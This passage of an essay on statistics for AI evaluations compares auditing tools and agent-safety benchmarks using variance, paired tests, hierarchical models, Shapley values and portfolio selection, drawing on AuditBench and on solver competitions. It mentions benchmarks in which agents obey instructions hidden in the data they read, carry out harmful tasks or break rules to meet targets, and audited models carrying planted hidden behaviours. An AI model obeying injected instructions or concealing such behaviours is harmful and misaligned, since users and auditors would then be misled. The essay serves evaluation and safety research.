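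Researchers can model each method as having several abilities, but they need results from many methods to estimate them. Even with so many models, the team had to add statistical assumptions to stabilise the simple version. AuditBench's 13 configurations would be far too few. The team also removed prompts on which every model had the same result, because these don't help distinguish the models. In a comparison of auditing tools, that step would remove the cases that every tool missed, so a report has to list those separately.

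### Agent-safety benchmarks that disagree

The same problem appears on a larger scale if we treat each benchmark as one kind of case. Li and colleagues ran 12 recent models on four agent-safety benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a target. Grok 4.20 had the worst result on AgentHarm, with a harm score of 0.74, and the best on AgentDojo, where 40% of attacks on it succeeded. GPT-5.4 scored 0.04 on AgentHarm, but every attack on it in AgentDojo succeeded.

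Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings and is 1 when they are all identical, was 0.10 (p = 0.94), lower than the 0.25 that four random rankings would average. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because the calculation covered the 11 models with complete results, and ten of those scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark barely ranked them. On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 scored between 0.04 and 0.20 on only 50 tasks, and many of those differences could be chance. The reversal between Grok and GPT-5.4 is much too large to be chance, and AgentDojo ranked the models similarly in four of its five simulated workplaces. So some of the disagreement is real, but the study can't show that the four rankings are unrelated.

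Wang and colleagues compared 18 older models on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and again the rankings differed. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm but the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a model may look safe because it is incompetent. Wang and colleagues argue that the disagreement doesn't invalidate any of the benchmarks, because they measure different behaviours. That seems right, since the rankings contradict each other only if someone reads each one as a ranking of general safety.

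### Rankings that change with the compute budget

Evaluators also choose how much computation each method gets. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave four open models between 64 and 4,096 tokens to answer each question from three maths and science benchmarks, for a total of 56,476 answers. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% with 256 tokens. With 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS led the runner-up, Qwen 3 32B, by 92.3% to 80.2%. Both leads were statistically significant.

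The leader also changed on the other two benchmarks, but the evidence there is less clear. GPT-OSS scored highest on both with the largest budget, by margins that could easily be due to chance (70.8% to 67.1% and 51.0% to 50.0%). Unfinished answers also counted as wrong, which lowered the scores of models that reason at length. On MATH-500, a harder set of maths problems, GPT-OSS led at 4,096 tokens, but Qwen led on the questions that all four models had finished. The right comparison depends on whether users will face the same limit.

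The token budget also affected how much the models' solved questions overlapped. On GSM8K, of the questions that at least one of two models solved, both solved an average of 29% with 256 tokens and 74% with 4,096. Two methods can therefore look complementary mainly because the budget was too small for either to finish. The experiment used small budgets and no safety tests, so it doesn't show how AuditBench's ranking would change if agents had more than 25,000 tokens. But a ranking of auditing tools should at least state the budget, and preferably include results at a second one.

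### The risk of choosing a flattering breakdown

One objection to reporting more breakdowns is that it gives researchers more chances to find one in which their own method wins. Even honest researchers can be misled. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge in their first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

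In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021), a guide to measuring how well a system works for different groups of people, Barocas, Guo and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which can only suggest what to test next. Confirmatory evaluations work best with a few important groups and enough data on each. Evaluators can apply this by choosing a short list of kinds of test case and one main weighting before they see any results, then publishing every breakdown on the list. They can also report patterns they notice later, labelled as exploratory, but those patterns need testing on new cases before anyone relies on them.

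Reporting only the mean doesn't avoid the problem, because the mean is just one possible weighting of the cases, chosen by whoever assembled them. Committing in advance doesn't fully solve it either, because a developer who knows a tool's strengths can define the kinds of cases to suit it. Readers can check for this only if they have the result for each case and can regroup the cases themselves.

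## Repeated runs and the uncertainty of a score

If researchers repeated an evaluation with new runs or new test cases from the same source, every score would change a little. The standard error is the typical distance between the score they got and the score that endless testing would give. A 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the score they got.

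### Where the variation comes from

Test cases differ in difficulty, so a score depends on which ones the designers included. A method can also succeed on a case in one run and fail on it in the next, because language models generate text partly at random.

The judge is another source of error. Grading the same output several times shows how often a judge's grades differ, but not whether the judge is too lenient. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. A method that succeeds in 30% of runs will score 33.5% on average, and more runs won't remove the extra 3.5 points. Evaluators need human grades on a sample of outputs to find this kind of error. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a statistical framework that checks the reliability of LLM judges while answering the main research question. *evalstats*, the software described in *How to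 Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), can correct a judge's scores if there are at least 15 human labels.

The method's settings, including its prompt and token budget, also matter. AuditBench ran one version of each tool, so its 16 runs per target can't show how much another prompt would have changed the result. To make a claim about a tool in general, an evaluator has to vary the settings.

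### More cases or more runs

Suppose a method succeeds on case $i$ with probability $p_i$, and an evaluator runs it $K$ times on each of $n$ cases. The observed success rate on that case differs from $p_i$ by chance, with variance $p_i(1-p_i)/K$. The probabilities themselves vary from case to case. Luck in the runs has nothing to do with which cases the designers chose, so the two variances add, and averaging over $n$ independent cases divides the total by $n$:

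$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{K}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the $p_i$, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an early guide to these methods for language models, gives an example in which the $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between cases is then 1/12, and the variance within them averages 1/6. Running each case twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and running each four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

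If the total number of runs is fixed, it is best to spread them over as many cases as possible. In Miller's example, 1,000 runs give a standard error of 1.6 points with 1,000 cases and 3.2 points with 100 cases. But new cases can be expensive, as in AuditBench, where each one is a separately trained model. If making a case costs as much as $c$ runs, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to use about

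$$K = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}}$$

runs per case. With Miller's variances and cases that cost as much as 50 runs each, that means ten runs per case.

An evaluator can estimate both variances by running each case several times in a pilot. With only one run per case, the evaluator can't separate them or tell whether a particular success was luck.

Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, makes runs more consistent but doesn't necessarily make the score more precise. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, a temperature of zero turns every $p_i$ into 0 or 1. This removes the variance within cases but triples the variance between them to 1/4, which extra runs can't reduce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most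 of the variation was between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

Wang also criticises the common shortcut of running the whole benchmark several times and reporting the spread of the overall scores. That spread leaves out the variation between cases and is a poor estimate of the variation between runs. In a simulation with 100 cases and five runs, calculating the variance within each case and then averaging gave an estimate whose own variance was about 500 times smaller than the shortcut's. This calculation requires the outcome of every run on every case.

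### Cases that come in groups

The formula above assumes that designers chose the cases independently, but AuditBench's 56 targets share only 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the default agent found Animal Welfare in 94% of its runs and Defer-To-Users in 27%. Much of its 35.5% score must therefore depend on which behaviours they included.

Treating all 896 runs as independent gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.355 \times 0.645/896}$, or 1.6 points. But for a claim about new behaviours of the same sort, the sample size is 14, the number of behaviours tested. If success rates vary across behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 points, which seems plausible given those two results, the standard error is about $30/\sqrt{14}$, or 8 points. With so few behaviours, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.16 instead of 1.96, so it would run from about 18% to 53%.

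The 1.6-point figure is also slightly too large for a claim about these 56 targets alone, because it includes real differences between behaviours as if they were random variation. Under the same assumption, the correct figure is at most about 1.2 points. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the cases in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar cases. A summary, NIST's *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A report should therefore state which one its error bars describe.

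More runs on the same targets barely reduce the uncertainty of claims about new behaviours. Doubling the runs to 896 would leave the standard error at about 8 points, whereas spreading those 896 runs over 28 behaviours would reduce it to about 6.

Survey researchers have a formula for the cost of grouping. If each group contributes $m$ results, the ordinary standard error has to grow by a factor of

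$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. In the AuditBench example, $m$ is 64 and $\rho$ is about 0.39, so the factor is 5.1, which turns 1.6 points into 8.

Qiu (2026) measured this effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many versions of each school maths problem from a template. The standard deviation of a model's score across draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time in the first design and 51% in the second. Grouping mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, where $\rho$ was typically 0.03 or 0.04.

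The usual correction, which Miller recommends, is the clustered standard error. It adds a term for the correlation between results in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error. But a correction based only on the evaluated cases needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tried a related method, the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups. The method's 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and never when all the programming tasks came from one repository.

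Qiu's solution is to estimate $\rho$ from a pilot or earlier results and widen the ordinary interval accordingly. When each problem counted as one pass-or-fail attempt, this brought coverage back to 93–98% on the concentrated designs. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new system, although $\rho$ varied considerably between systems. Designers of auditing benchmarks could try the same with results from earlier tools.

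Not every grouping adds uncertainty. Qiu showed that the formula also fits groups such as difficulty levels, whose mix a designer can hold constant. AuditBench holds its mix of training methods constant by including every behaviour under all four combinations. The training methods add uncertainty only to claims about other ways of training a model, and two ways of planting a behaviour are far too few to estimate how much.

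### Comparing two methods on the same cases

Here are two invented results tables, each with one run of methods A and B on the same 100 cases.

| | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 55 | 30 |
| Only A succeeds | 7 | 32 |
| Only B succeeds | 3 | 28 |
| Neither succeeds | 35 | 10 |
| Scores of A and B | 62% and 58% | 62% and 58% |
| Standard error of the difference | 3.1 points | 7.7 points |
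| Union coverage | 65% | 90% |

A paired comparison looks at the difference on each case, which is $+1$ if only A succeeds, $-1$ if only B succeeds and 0 otherwise. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the shares of cases that only A and only B solve, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q_A+q_B-(q_A-q_B)^2}{n}}.$$

Someone who knew only the two scores would have to treat them as independent, and would calculate an error of 6.9 points for both tables. Pairing reduces the error by more than half in the first table, where A and B have the same outcome on 90 cases. It increases the error in the second table, because the methods agree less often than they would by chance. Miller calls the gain from pairing "free", and comparisons of two similar language models usually do gain from it. For complementary methods, pairing may widen the interval, but the paired interval is still the correct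 one.

So it can be very hard to tell which of two complementary methods has the higher mean score. By Miller's sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 480 cases like those in the first table, or about 2,900 like those in the second. Someone who can use both methods may not care which scores higher, since together they cover 90% of the cases in the second table. Some of that coverage could be luck, though, because each method was run only once.

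Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of the difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. This rule of thumb gives 4.9 points here, which is too high for the first table and too low for the second. Wang suggests that the rule works because language models are trained on similar data and get similar questions wrong. Auditing tools can be much less alike, and Wang's data came only from tests of correctness, so evaluators should calculate the paired standard error from their own results.

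The same caution applies to Wang's finding that, in paired comparisons, scores usually vary more between runs than between questions. When they do, averaging over several runs is very effective. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 in a paired one averaged over many runs. Extra runs help less with complementary methods, because their real strengths differ from case to case and averaging doesn't remove that variation.

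In AuditBench, the agent scored 4.6 points lower on the 56 targets with Petri's transcripts than without them. That drop is slightly more than two standard errors, even if we treat all the runs as independent, so it probably isn't just chance variation between runs. But the transcripts raised the success rate by 38 points on Defer-To-Users and lowered it by 36 on Animal Welfare. Those two results would make the standard error across behaviours 3.9 points even if the other 12 had all shown the same difference. AuditBench therefore can't show whether Petri's transcripts would help or hurt on a new set of behaviours.

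### Small benchmarks

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred cases. In their simulations with 100 cases, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and intervals from smaller samples did so less often.

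A shortfall of 2.5 percentage points may not matter much, but the method fails completely at the extremes. If a tool fails in all 16 runs on a target, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tool could never succeed. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, extends from 0% to 19%. A simple Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, is nearly the same.

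Bowyer and colleagues found that for grouped cases, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size they tried. Their main simulations favoured the Bayesian methods, because the data came from the distributions those methods assumed. They also tested data that didn't match those assumptions, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the conventional ones.

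Sources also disagree about how to tell whether two methods differ. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding runs until each interval is narrow enough and declaring a difference only when the intervals don't overlap. This rule can miss real differences. On one AuditBench model that was biased against AI regulation, the default agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, and the agent with sparse autoencoders in 8. The Wilson intervals, roughly 1–28% and 28–72%, overlap by a fraction of a percentage point, but Fisher's exact test, which compares the two results directly, gives a p-value of 0.015. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself, as Miller, Bowyer and colleagues, and *evalstats* all recommend.

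### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the results for all behaviours together, so that each estimate draws on the others. For a comparison of auditing tools, a simple version is

$$\ln\frac{p_{m,b}}{1-p_{m,b}} = \alpha_m + \beta_b + \gamma_{m,b},$$

where $p_{m,b}$ is the chance that method $m$ finds behaviour $b$. The method's general strength is $\alpha_m$, and $\beta_b$ measures how easy the behaviour is to find. The last term, $\gamma_{m,b}$, is any extra advantage or disadvantage that the method has on that behaviour. The model estimates how widely the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ terms vary, and a full version would add a term for each target.

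Finding complementary methods requires the $\gamma$ term. Without it, the model would rank the methods in the same order on every behaviour, as an item response model with a single ability does.

Hierarchical models move each estimate towards the average, and move it further when there is less data. Suppose again that success rates across behaviours average 35.5% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and that they follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for rates. A tool that succeeds in its only run on a behaviour would get an estimate of 61% instead of 100%, and one that succeeds in 15 of 16 runs would get 89% instead of 94%. This guards against reading too much into a lucky run, but it can also hide a rare strength if the evaluator made only one or two runs.

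The UK AI Security Institute has released software for fitting such models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, argue that Miller's methods need at least 20 to 30 results per group, while hierarchical Bayesian models remain stable with fewer. That advantage matters for expensive tests of AI agents, but one of their main examples doesn't demonstrate it. They analysed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and reported that ordinary standard errors were much narrower than their model's intervals, but they were comparing one standard error with a 95% interval. The ordinary 95% intervals are about 44–50% for coding and 83–85% for reasoning, almost identical to their model's 44–49% and 83–85%.

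Their overall estimate did change substantially, from about 78% when all the questions are averaged to about 65% in the model, midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues say the ordinary average overestimates performance, but most of the gap comes from giving the two domains equal weight, which is a choice about what the score should mean. Two domains also provide very little information about how much domains vary in general, so the uncertainty in the overall estimate depends heavily on the prior, the assumptions a Bayesian model starts with.

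They also count two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is risky with small samples, because a model with only a few runs has a wide interval that could contain almost any other.

Keller and colleagues applied hierarchical models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, the estimates were similar to ordinary averages but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check. Hierarchical models also separate variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. For example, a group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. Results varied more between runs of the same question for the fallacies, and more between questions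 for the tables. Extra runs would therefore reduce uncertainty more for the fallacies, while extra questions would reduce it more for the tables.

There is no agreed minimum amount of data. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, Luettgau and colleagues are willing to work with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, and *evalstats* reports no statistics below 15. That last cutoff would narrowly exclude AuditBench if it were applied to behaviours.

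The two Bayesian papers also disagree about priors. Bowyer and colleagues prefer uniform priors, so that the benchmark results determine the error bars. Luettgau and colleagues think that evaluators usually know that some success rates are implausible, and should use a mildly informative prior to reflect this. The choice hardly matters with thousands of questions but could matter with 14 behaviours, so an evaluator should fit the model with both kinds of prior and report any conclusion that changes.

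## Measuring what each method adds to the others

In the ten-case table, method A solved cases 1 to 6, B solved 1 to 5, C solved 7 to 9, and none of them solved case 10. Several measures show what each method adds to the others, but they can give different results for which method matters most. None of these measures accounts for the possibility that some ticks in the table may be due to luck.

### Overlap between methods

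The simplest measure is the union coverage of all the methods minus the score of the best single method. Here it is 90% minus 60%, or 30 percentage points, which is the most anyone could gain by adding B and C to A. Researchers who study solvers usually describe this in terms of an oracle, a hypothetical chooser that picks the best method for each case. When each method is run once per case, the oracle's score equals the union coverage.

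*On the Influence of the Feature Computation Budget on Per-Instance Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines complementarity as this gap, and picks sets of four optimisation programs to make it large. That suits a study of how much a good chooser can gain, but not someone who wants to solve as many cases as possible, since a set can have a large gap just because its best member is weak. A with C and B with C both have a gap of three cases (nine against six, and eight against five), but A with C solves one more case.

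Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two methods as the number of cases both solved divided by the number at least one solved. A and B have a similarity of 5/6, or 0.83, and C has a similarity of 0 with either of them. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) gave nine language models the same puzzles. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 139 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, solved 127. At least one of them solved 154 puzzles and both solved 112, so their similarity is 112/154, or 0.73.

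A similarity close to 1 means two methods are nearly interchangeable, but a low similarity doesn't mean they complement each other. If one method solves ten cases and another solves only one of those ten, their similarity is 0.1 and the second adds nothing. In Guedes de Souza and Panisson's experiment with school maths problems, the average similarity between models was lowest, at 0.05, when answers were limited to 64 tokens, but the oracle's lead over the best single model was largest, at 16.9 points, with about 256 tokens. With 64 tokens, the models presumably solved too few problems for choosing among them to help much.

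Disagreement between methods can likewise overstate how much combining them would help. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks that involve translating advanced mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean. Some models succeeded and others failed on 153 tasks, yet the best model solved 281 tasks and at least one of the nine solved 282, so combining them added only one task. By contrast, *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice problems in office work without being told to look, found that each of the top eight models passed at least two tasks that the other seven failed. There were 44 such tasks in total.

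Pairwise figures can't show how three or more methods overlap, so a report should also count the cases solved by each exact combination of methods. In the ten-case table, both A and B solved five cases that C missed, only A solved one, only C solved three, and no method solved the remaining one. These four counts are enough to calculate every measure in this section. An UpSet plot shows such counts as bars, one for each combination. *Oracle, will I ever learn?* (2026) used these plots to compare programs that predict missing facts in a database. On one dataset, all the programs failed on 38% of the queries, all succeeded on 10%, and only NBFNet solved another 7%. Each of four weaker programs still raised the number of solved queries by more than 1% when added to all the others.

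### Marginal contribution and Shapley value

A method's marginal contribution is the amount by which union coverage falls when someone removes it from the full set:

$$M_m = U(S) - U(S \setminus \{m\}).$$

For success-or-failure results, this is the share of cases that only method $m$ solved. The number of such cases is 1 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C.

A method's mean score is what it adds when no other method has been tried, and its marginal contribution is what it adds after all the others have been. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings fairly, is the average of what the method adds across every order in which the methods could be tried.

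| Order of arrival | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The three measures give three different rankings.

| Measure, in cases | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 6 | 5 | 3 | A, B, C |
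| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 3 | C, A, B |
| Shapley value | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | A, C, B |

Nobody needs to list the orders for success-or-failure results. Each solved case is worth one point, and the methods that solved it split the point equally. If $k_i$ methods solved case $i$, then

$$\phi_m = \sum_{i:\,k_i>0} \frac{x_{m,i}}{k_i}.$$

A and B each get half a point for each of cases 1 to 5, A gets the whole point for case 6, and C gets three whole points. Splitting each point equally among the methods that solve the case works because, in any order, the whole point goes to the first of those methods, and each is equally likely to come first. For AuditBench's 13 configurations, this shortcut avoids going through more than six billion orders.

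Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, brought this measure to solver competitions. A portfolio is a set of methods meant to be used together. They point out that the Shapley value is the only way to share credit that has four properties: the shares add up to the portfolio's total, a method that never adds anything gets nothing, interchangeable methods get the same share, and shares calculated on separate sets of results can be added together. On a single case, the first three properties require an equal split among the solvers that solved it, and the fourth allows these shares to be added across cases.

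They also proved that the calculation stays fast for graded results, as long as the portfolio's result on each case is that of its best member. Credit is then split in layers, with each layer divided equally among the methods that reach it. On the AuditBench model that was biased against AI regulation, the default agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, sparse autoencoders in 8, activation oracles in 14, and two scaffolded tools in 15 each. All five configurations share the first success, four share the next seven, three share the next six, and the two scaffolded tools share the last one. The default agent therefore gets 0.2, sparse autoencoders 1.95, activation oracles 3.95, and each scaffolded tool 4.45, which add up to 15. Every configuration's marginal contribution is zero because the two best tools tie.

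### Copies and latecomers

Adding an exact copy of A to the ten-case table affects each measure differently. By mean score, the copy ties for first place and pushes B down to third, so a developer can rank high on a leaderboard by copying. The marginal contributions of A and its copy are both zero, although removing both would lose a case. A's Shapley value falls from 3.5 to 2.17, which puts C first, even though no method's results have changed. A and its copy together get 4.33 points, more than A had alone, so a developer can still gain credit by entering near-duplicates.

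Near-copies are common in practice. *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) measured how much individual solvers contributed to SATzilla, a program that predicts which solver will do best on each SAT problem. Solving a SAT problem means determining whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. SATzilla's solvers for randomly generated problems included two versions of one called March. Removing one version made no difference to the share of solvable problems that SATzilla solved. Removing the other lowered that share by 0.2 percentage points, but removing both lowered it by 4.0 points. Calculating marginal contributions for groups of related methods as well would reveal such shared contributions. In AuditBench, for example, that would mean removing all five white-box tools together.

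A scoring rule can also reward rarity too much. The SAT competitions of 2005 and 2007 used "purse scoring", which gave extra credit for problems that other solvers couldn't solve. In 2007, the solver TTS won a silver medal after solving 39 problems, including 12 that no other solver solved, while Minisat solved 72 and got bronze. The organisers had dropped the rule by the 2009 competition.

Two current competitions take a more cautious approach. *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (Sutcliffe, 2026) describes a theorem-proving contest that ranks systems by the number of problems they solve and separately reports each system's "state-of-the-art contribution". This score is the average share of systems that failed on each problem the system solved, excluding problems that every system solved. In the ten-case table, C would get 0.67, A 0.39 and B 0.33. Because the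 score is an average, a system that solves only one rarely solved problem can come top, so the score would make a poor main ranking. The calculation leaves out the previous year's winners when they are earlier versions of competing systems. In SMT-COMP (2026), a contest for a related kind of solver, a solver derived from another can win competition-wide recognition only if it significantly outperforms the original in at least one division.

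Another problem is that a new method based on an old one takes about half of the old one's credit. Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, proposed averaging only over orders in which older methods arrive first. If B had come out a year before A, with C arriving in either year, B would get 5 points, A 1 and C 3. In their analysis of SAT competitions from 2007 to 2014, the 2014 solver dimetheus ranked first on random problems by the ordinary Shapley value but ninth by the time-ordered one, because strong early solvers could already handle many of the problems it solved. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), which used Shapley values to track progress in SAT solving, also warned that the ordinary version is often unfair to older solvers. The ordinary value is more relevant to someone choosing tools today, who doesn't need to know which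 method solved a case first.

### Evidence from solver competitions

Fréchette and colleagues recalculated the results of several SAT competitions. In the 2014 track for problems designed to be difficult, 33 solvers attempted 300 problems. glueSplit_clasp solved the most, 208, including two that no other solver solved. SparrowToRiss solved 206, each of which at least one other solver also solved, so its marginal contribution was practically zero. But it had the highest Shapley value, 12.54 against 11.89 for glueSplit_clasp, because many of the problems it solved were solved by few others.

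That lead is only about two-thirds of a problem, and a different selection of problems could easily reverse it. The more convincing result is that only three of the 33 solvers solved anything that all the others missed, so marginal contributions hardly distinguish the other 30. Two versions of a solver called Riss each solved 172 problems and had a marginal contribution of zero, but a Shapley value of 6.92.

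A larger reversal occurred in the 2013 track for problems from real applications, where the solver minipure ranked third from last of 28 by problems solved but second by Shapley value. It also narrowly had the highest marginal contribution, as one of five solvers that each solved a single problem no other solver could. In the 2014 track for random problems, however, the number of problems solved and the Shapley value put all ten solvers in the same order.

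Xu and colleagues found a similar case in the 2011 competition. Sol ranked 11th of 24 solvers in one track, but without it SATzilla would have solved 8.1% fewer of the solvable problems, the largest loss for any solver in that track. This figure measures the loss to a program that has to choose a solver, which can differ from the loss in union coverage. Without a solver called Glucose2, SATzilla would have solved 3.6% fewer of the problems, but union coverage would not have changed, since other solvers could have solved the same problems if SATzilla had chosen them. Removing another solver, in a different track, made SATzilla slightly better, so an extra method can worsen a program that chooses among methods even though it can never lower union coverage.

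The most extreme reversal comes from Wagner, Lindauer and colleagues (2016), in *A case study of algorithm selection for the traveling thief problem*. In this problem, a thief must plan a route through a set of cities and choose what to steal along the way, while a heavier bag slows the thief down. Wagner and colleagues ran 21 programs on 9,720 versions of the problem. The program CS2SA had the lowest average score and the lowest Shapley value, but the largest marginal contribution. S5 had the highest average score and the highest Shapley value, but the third-largest marginal contribution.

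CS2SA's average was low largely because it crashed on 6,284 of the problems. Each crash scored −1, on a scale where the worst finished solution scored 0 and the best scored 1, so its average could not have been above about −0.29 however well it did on the rest. The penalty probably lowered its Shapley value too, because that value includes the orders in which CS2SA is added first. Wagner and colleagues expect a much better average once someone fixes the crashes. An evaluator who finds a method with a very low mean and a high marginal contribution should therefore check for crashes and timeouts before describing it as a specialist.

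### Choosing a small set of methods

An evaluator may want the smallest set of methods that reaches some target, such as 90% coverage. The usual approach is greedy addition, which starts with the best method and repeatedly adds the one that solves the most remaining cases, until the set reaches the target or no other method solves any of the remaining cases. In the ten-case table, this picks A and then C, which together cover 90% of all the cases and 100% of those that some method solved, so the evaluator has to specify which of these percentages the target refers to.

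How much a method adds depends heavily on which methods were added before it, so it doesn't measure the method's value. In *Puzzling-Bench*, the best model was GPT-6.1 Sol, and the best addition was Opus 4.8, which solved 18 puzzles that GPT-6.1 Sol had not. The newer Opus 5.5 solved more puzzles in total than Opus 4.8, but it would have added 12 at that point. After Opus 4.8 and two other models had been added, it added only one.

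Greedy addition doesn't always find the smallest set of methods. Suppose there are six cases, and method D solves 1 to 3, E solves 4 to 6, and F solves 2 to 5. Greedy addition starts with F because it solves the most cases, then needs both D and E to cover cases 1 and 6, even though D and E alone cover all six. A classic mathematical result guarantees that a greedy set covers at least 63% as many cases as the best set of the same size, which still allows a substantial loss.

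*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) applied greedy addition to nine models and 2,005 questions about cancer care, and describes the result as an upper bound on what a combination could achieve. That is true of the final figure, which includes all nine models, but for smaller sets, a different set of the same size might cover more questions. Nine models form only 511 possible sets, and AuditBench's 13 configurations form only 8,191, so a computer can check them all quickly. Greedy addition is for comparisons with too many methods to check every set.

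Dang (2022), in *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results*, used exact methods on the MiniZinc Challenge, an annual contest for programs that solve scheduling and other constraint problems. Finding the smallest set of solvers that matched the oracle took a few seconds for each track. Dang then searched that set for the best subset of each size. In one track of the 2021 contest, the winner, OR-Tools, alone reached 49.8% of the oracle's performance. The best solver to pair with it was Yuck, which had finished second to last, and together they reached 62.0%. Adding a third solver raised this to 75.6%, but matching the oracle took nine solvers.

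In all three years for which Dang lists the best sets, each set contained the next smaller one, so adding solvers greedily from the same pool would have found them too. The number of solvers needed is probably higher than it would be for auditing tools, because MiniZinc's scores reward speed and solution quality as well as success. A solver can belong in the best set just because it is slightly faster on a few problems that others also solve.

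Taking the methods with the highest Shapley values is not a reliable substitute for searching for the best combination. Suppose P and Q solve the same eight cases, and R solves three others. P and Q each have a Shapley value of four and R has three, so the top two cover eight cases, while P and R would cover eleven. Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles (2023), in *Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory*, compared ways of choosing five algorithms in ten problem collections. Choosing by Shapley value beat choosing by average performance in five collections and lost in the other five, once by a tiny margin. Their method, which selects algorithms that do best at some level of difficulty, came first in eight of the ten.

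However the evaluator chooses the set, its coverage on the cases used for choosing will usually overestimate its coverage on new cases, because the search favours methods that happened to do well on the cases used. Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles used ten-fold cross-validation to avoid this, as Xu and colleagues had done for SATzilla. They divided the cases into ten parts, chose the algorithms using nine, measured performance on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

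With AuditBench, each part should be a whole behaviour, because four target models share each behaviour. An evaluator could leave out one behaviour, choose the set of methods from the results on the other 13, record the set's coverage on the four omitted targets, and repeat this for each behaviour. The report should give the average coverage from these tests alongside the coverage on all the cases, and list how often each method was chosen. The evaluator should also test the single best method this way, since it too is chosen after seeing results. If the goal is 90% coverage on new cases, a set that only just reaches 90% on the known cases will probably fall short.

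## Telling complementary methods from lucky runs

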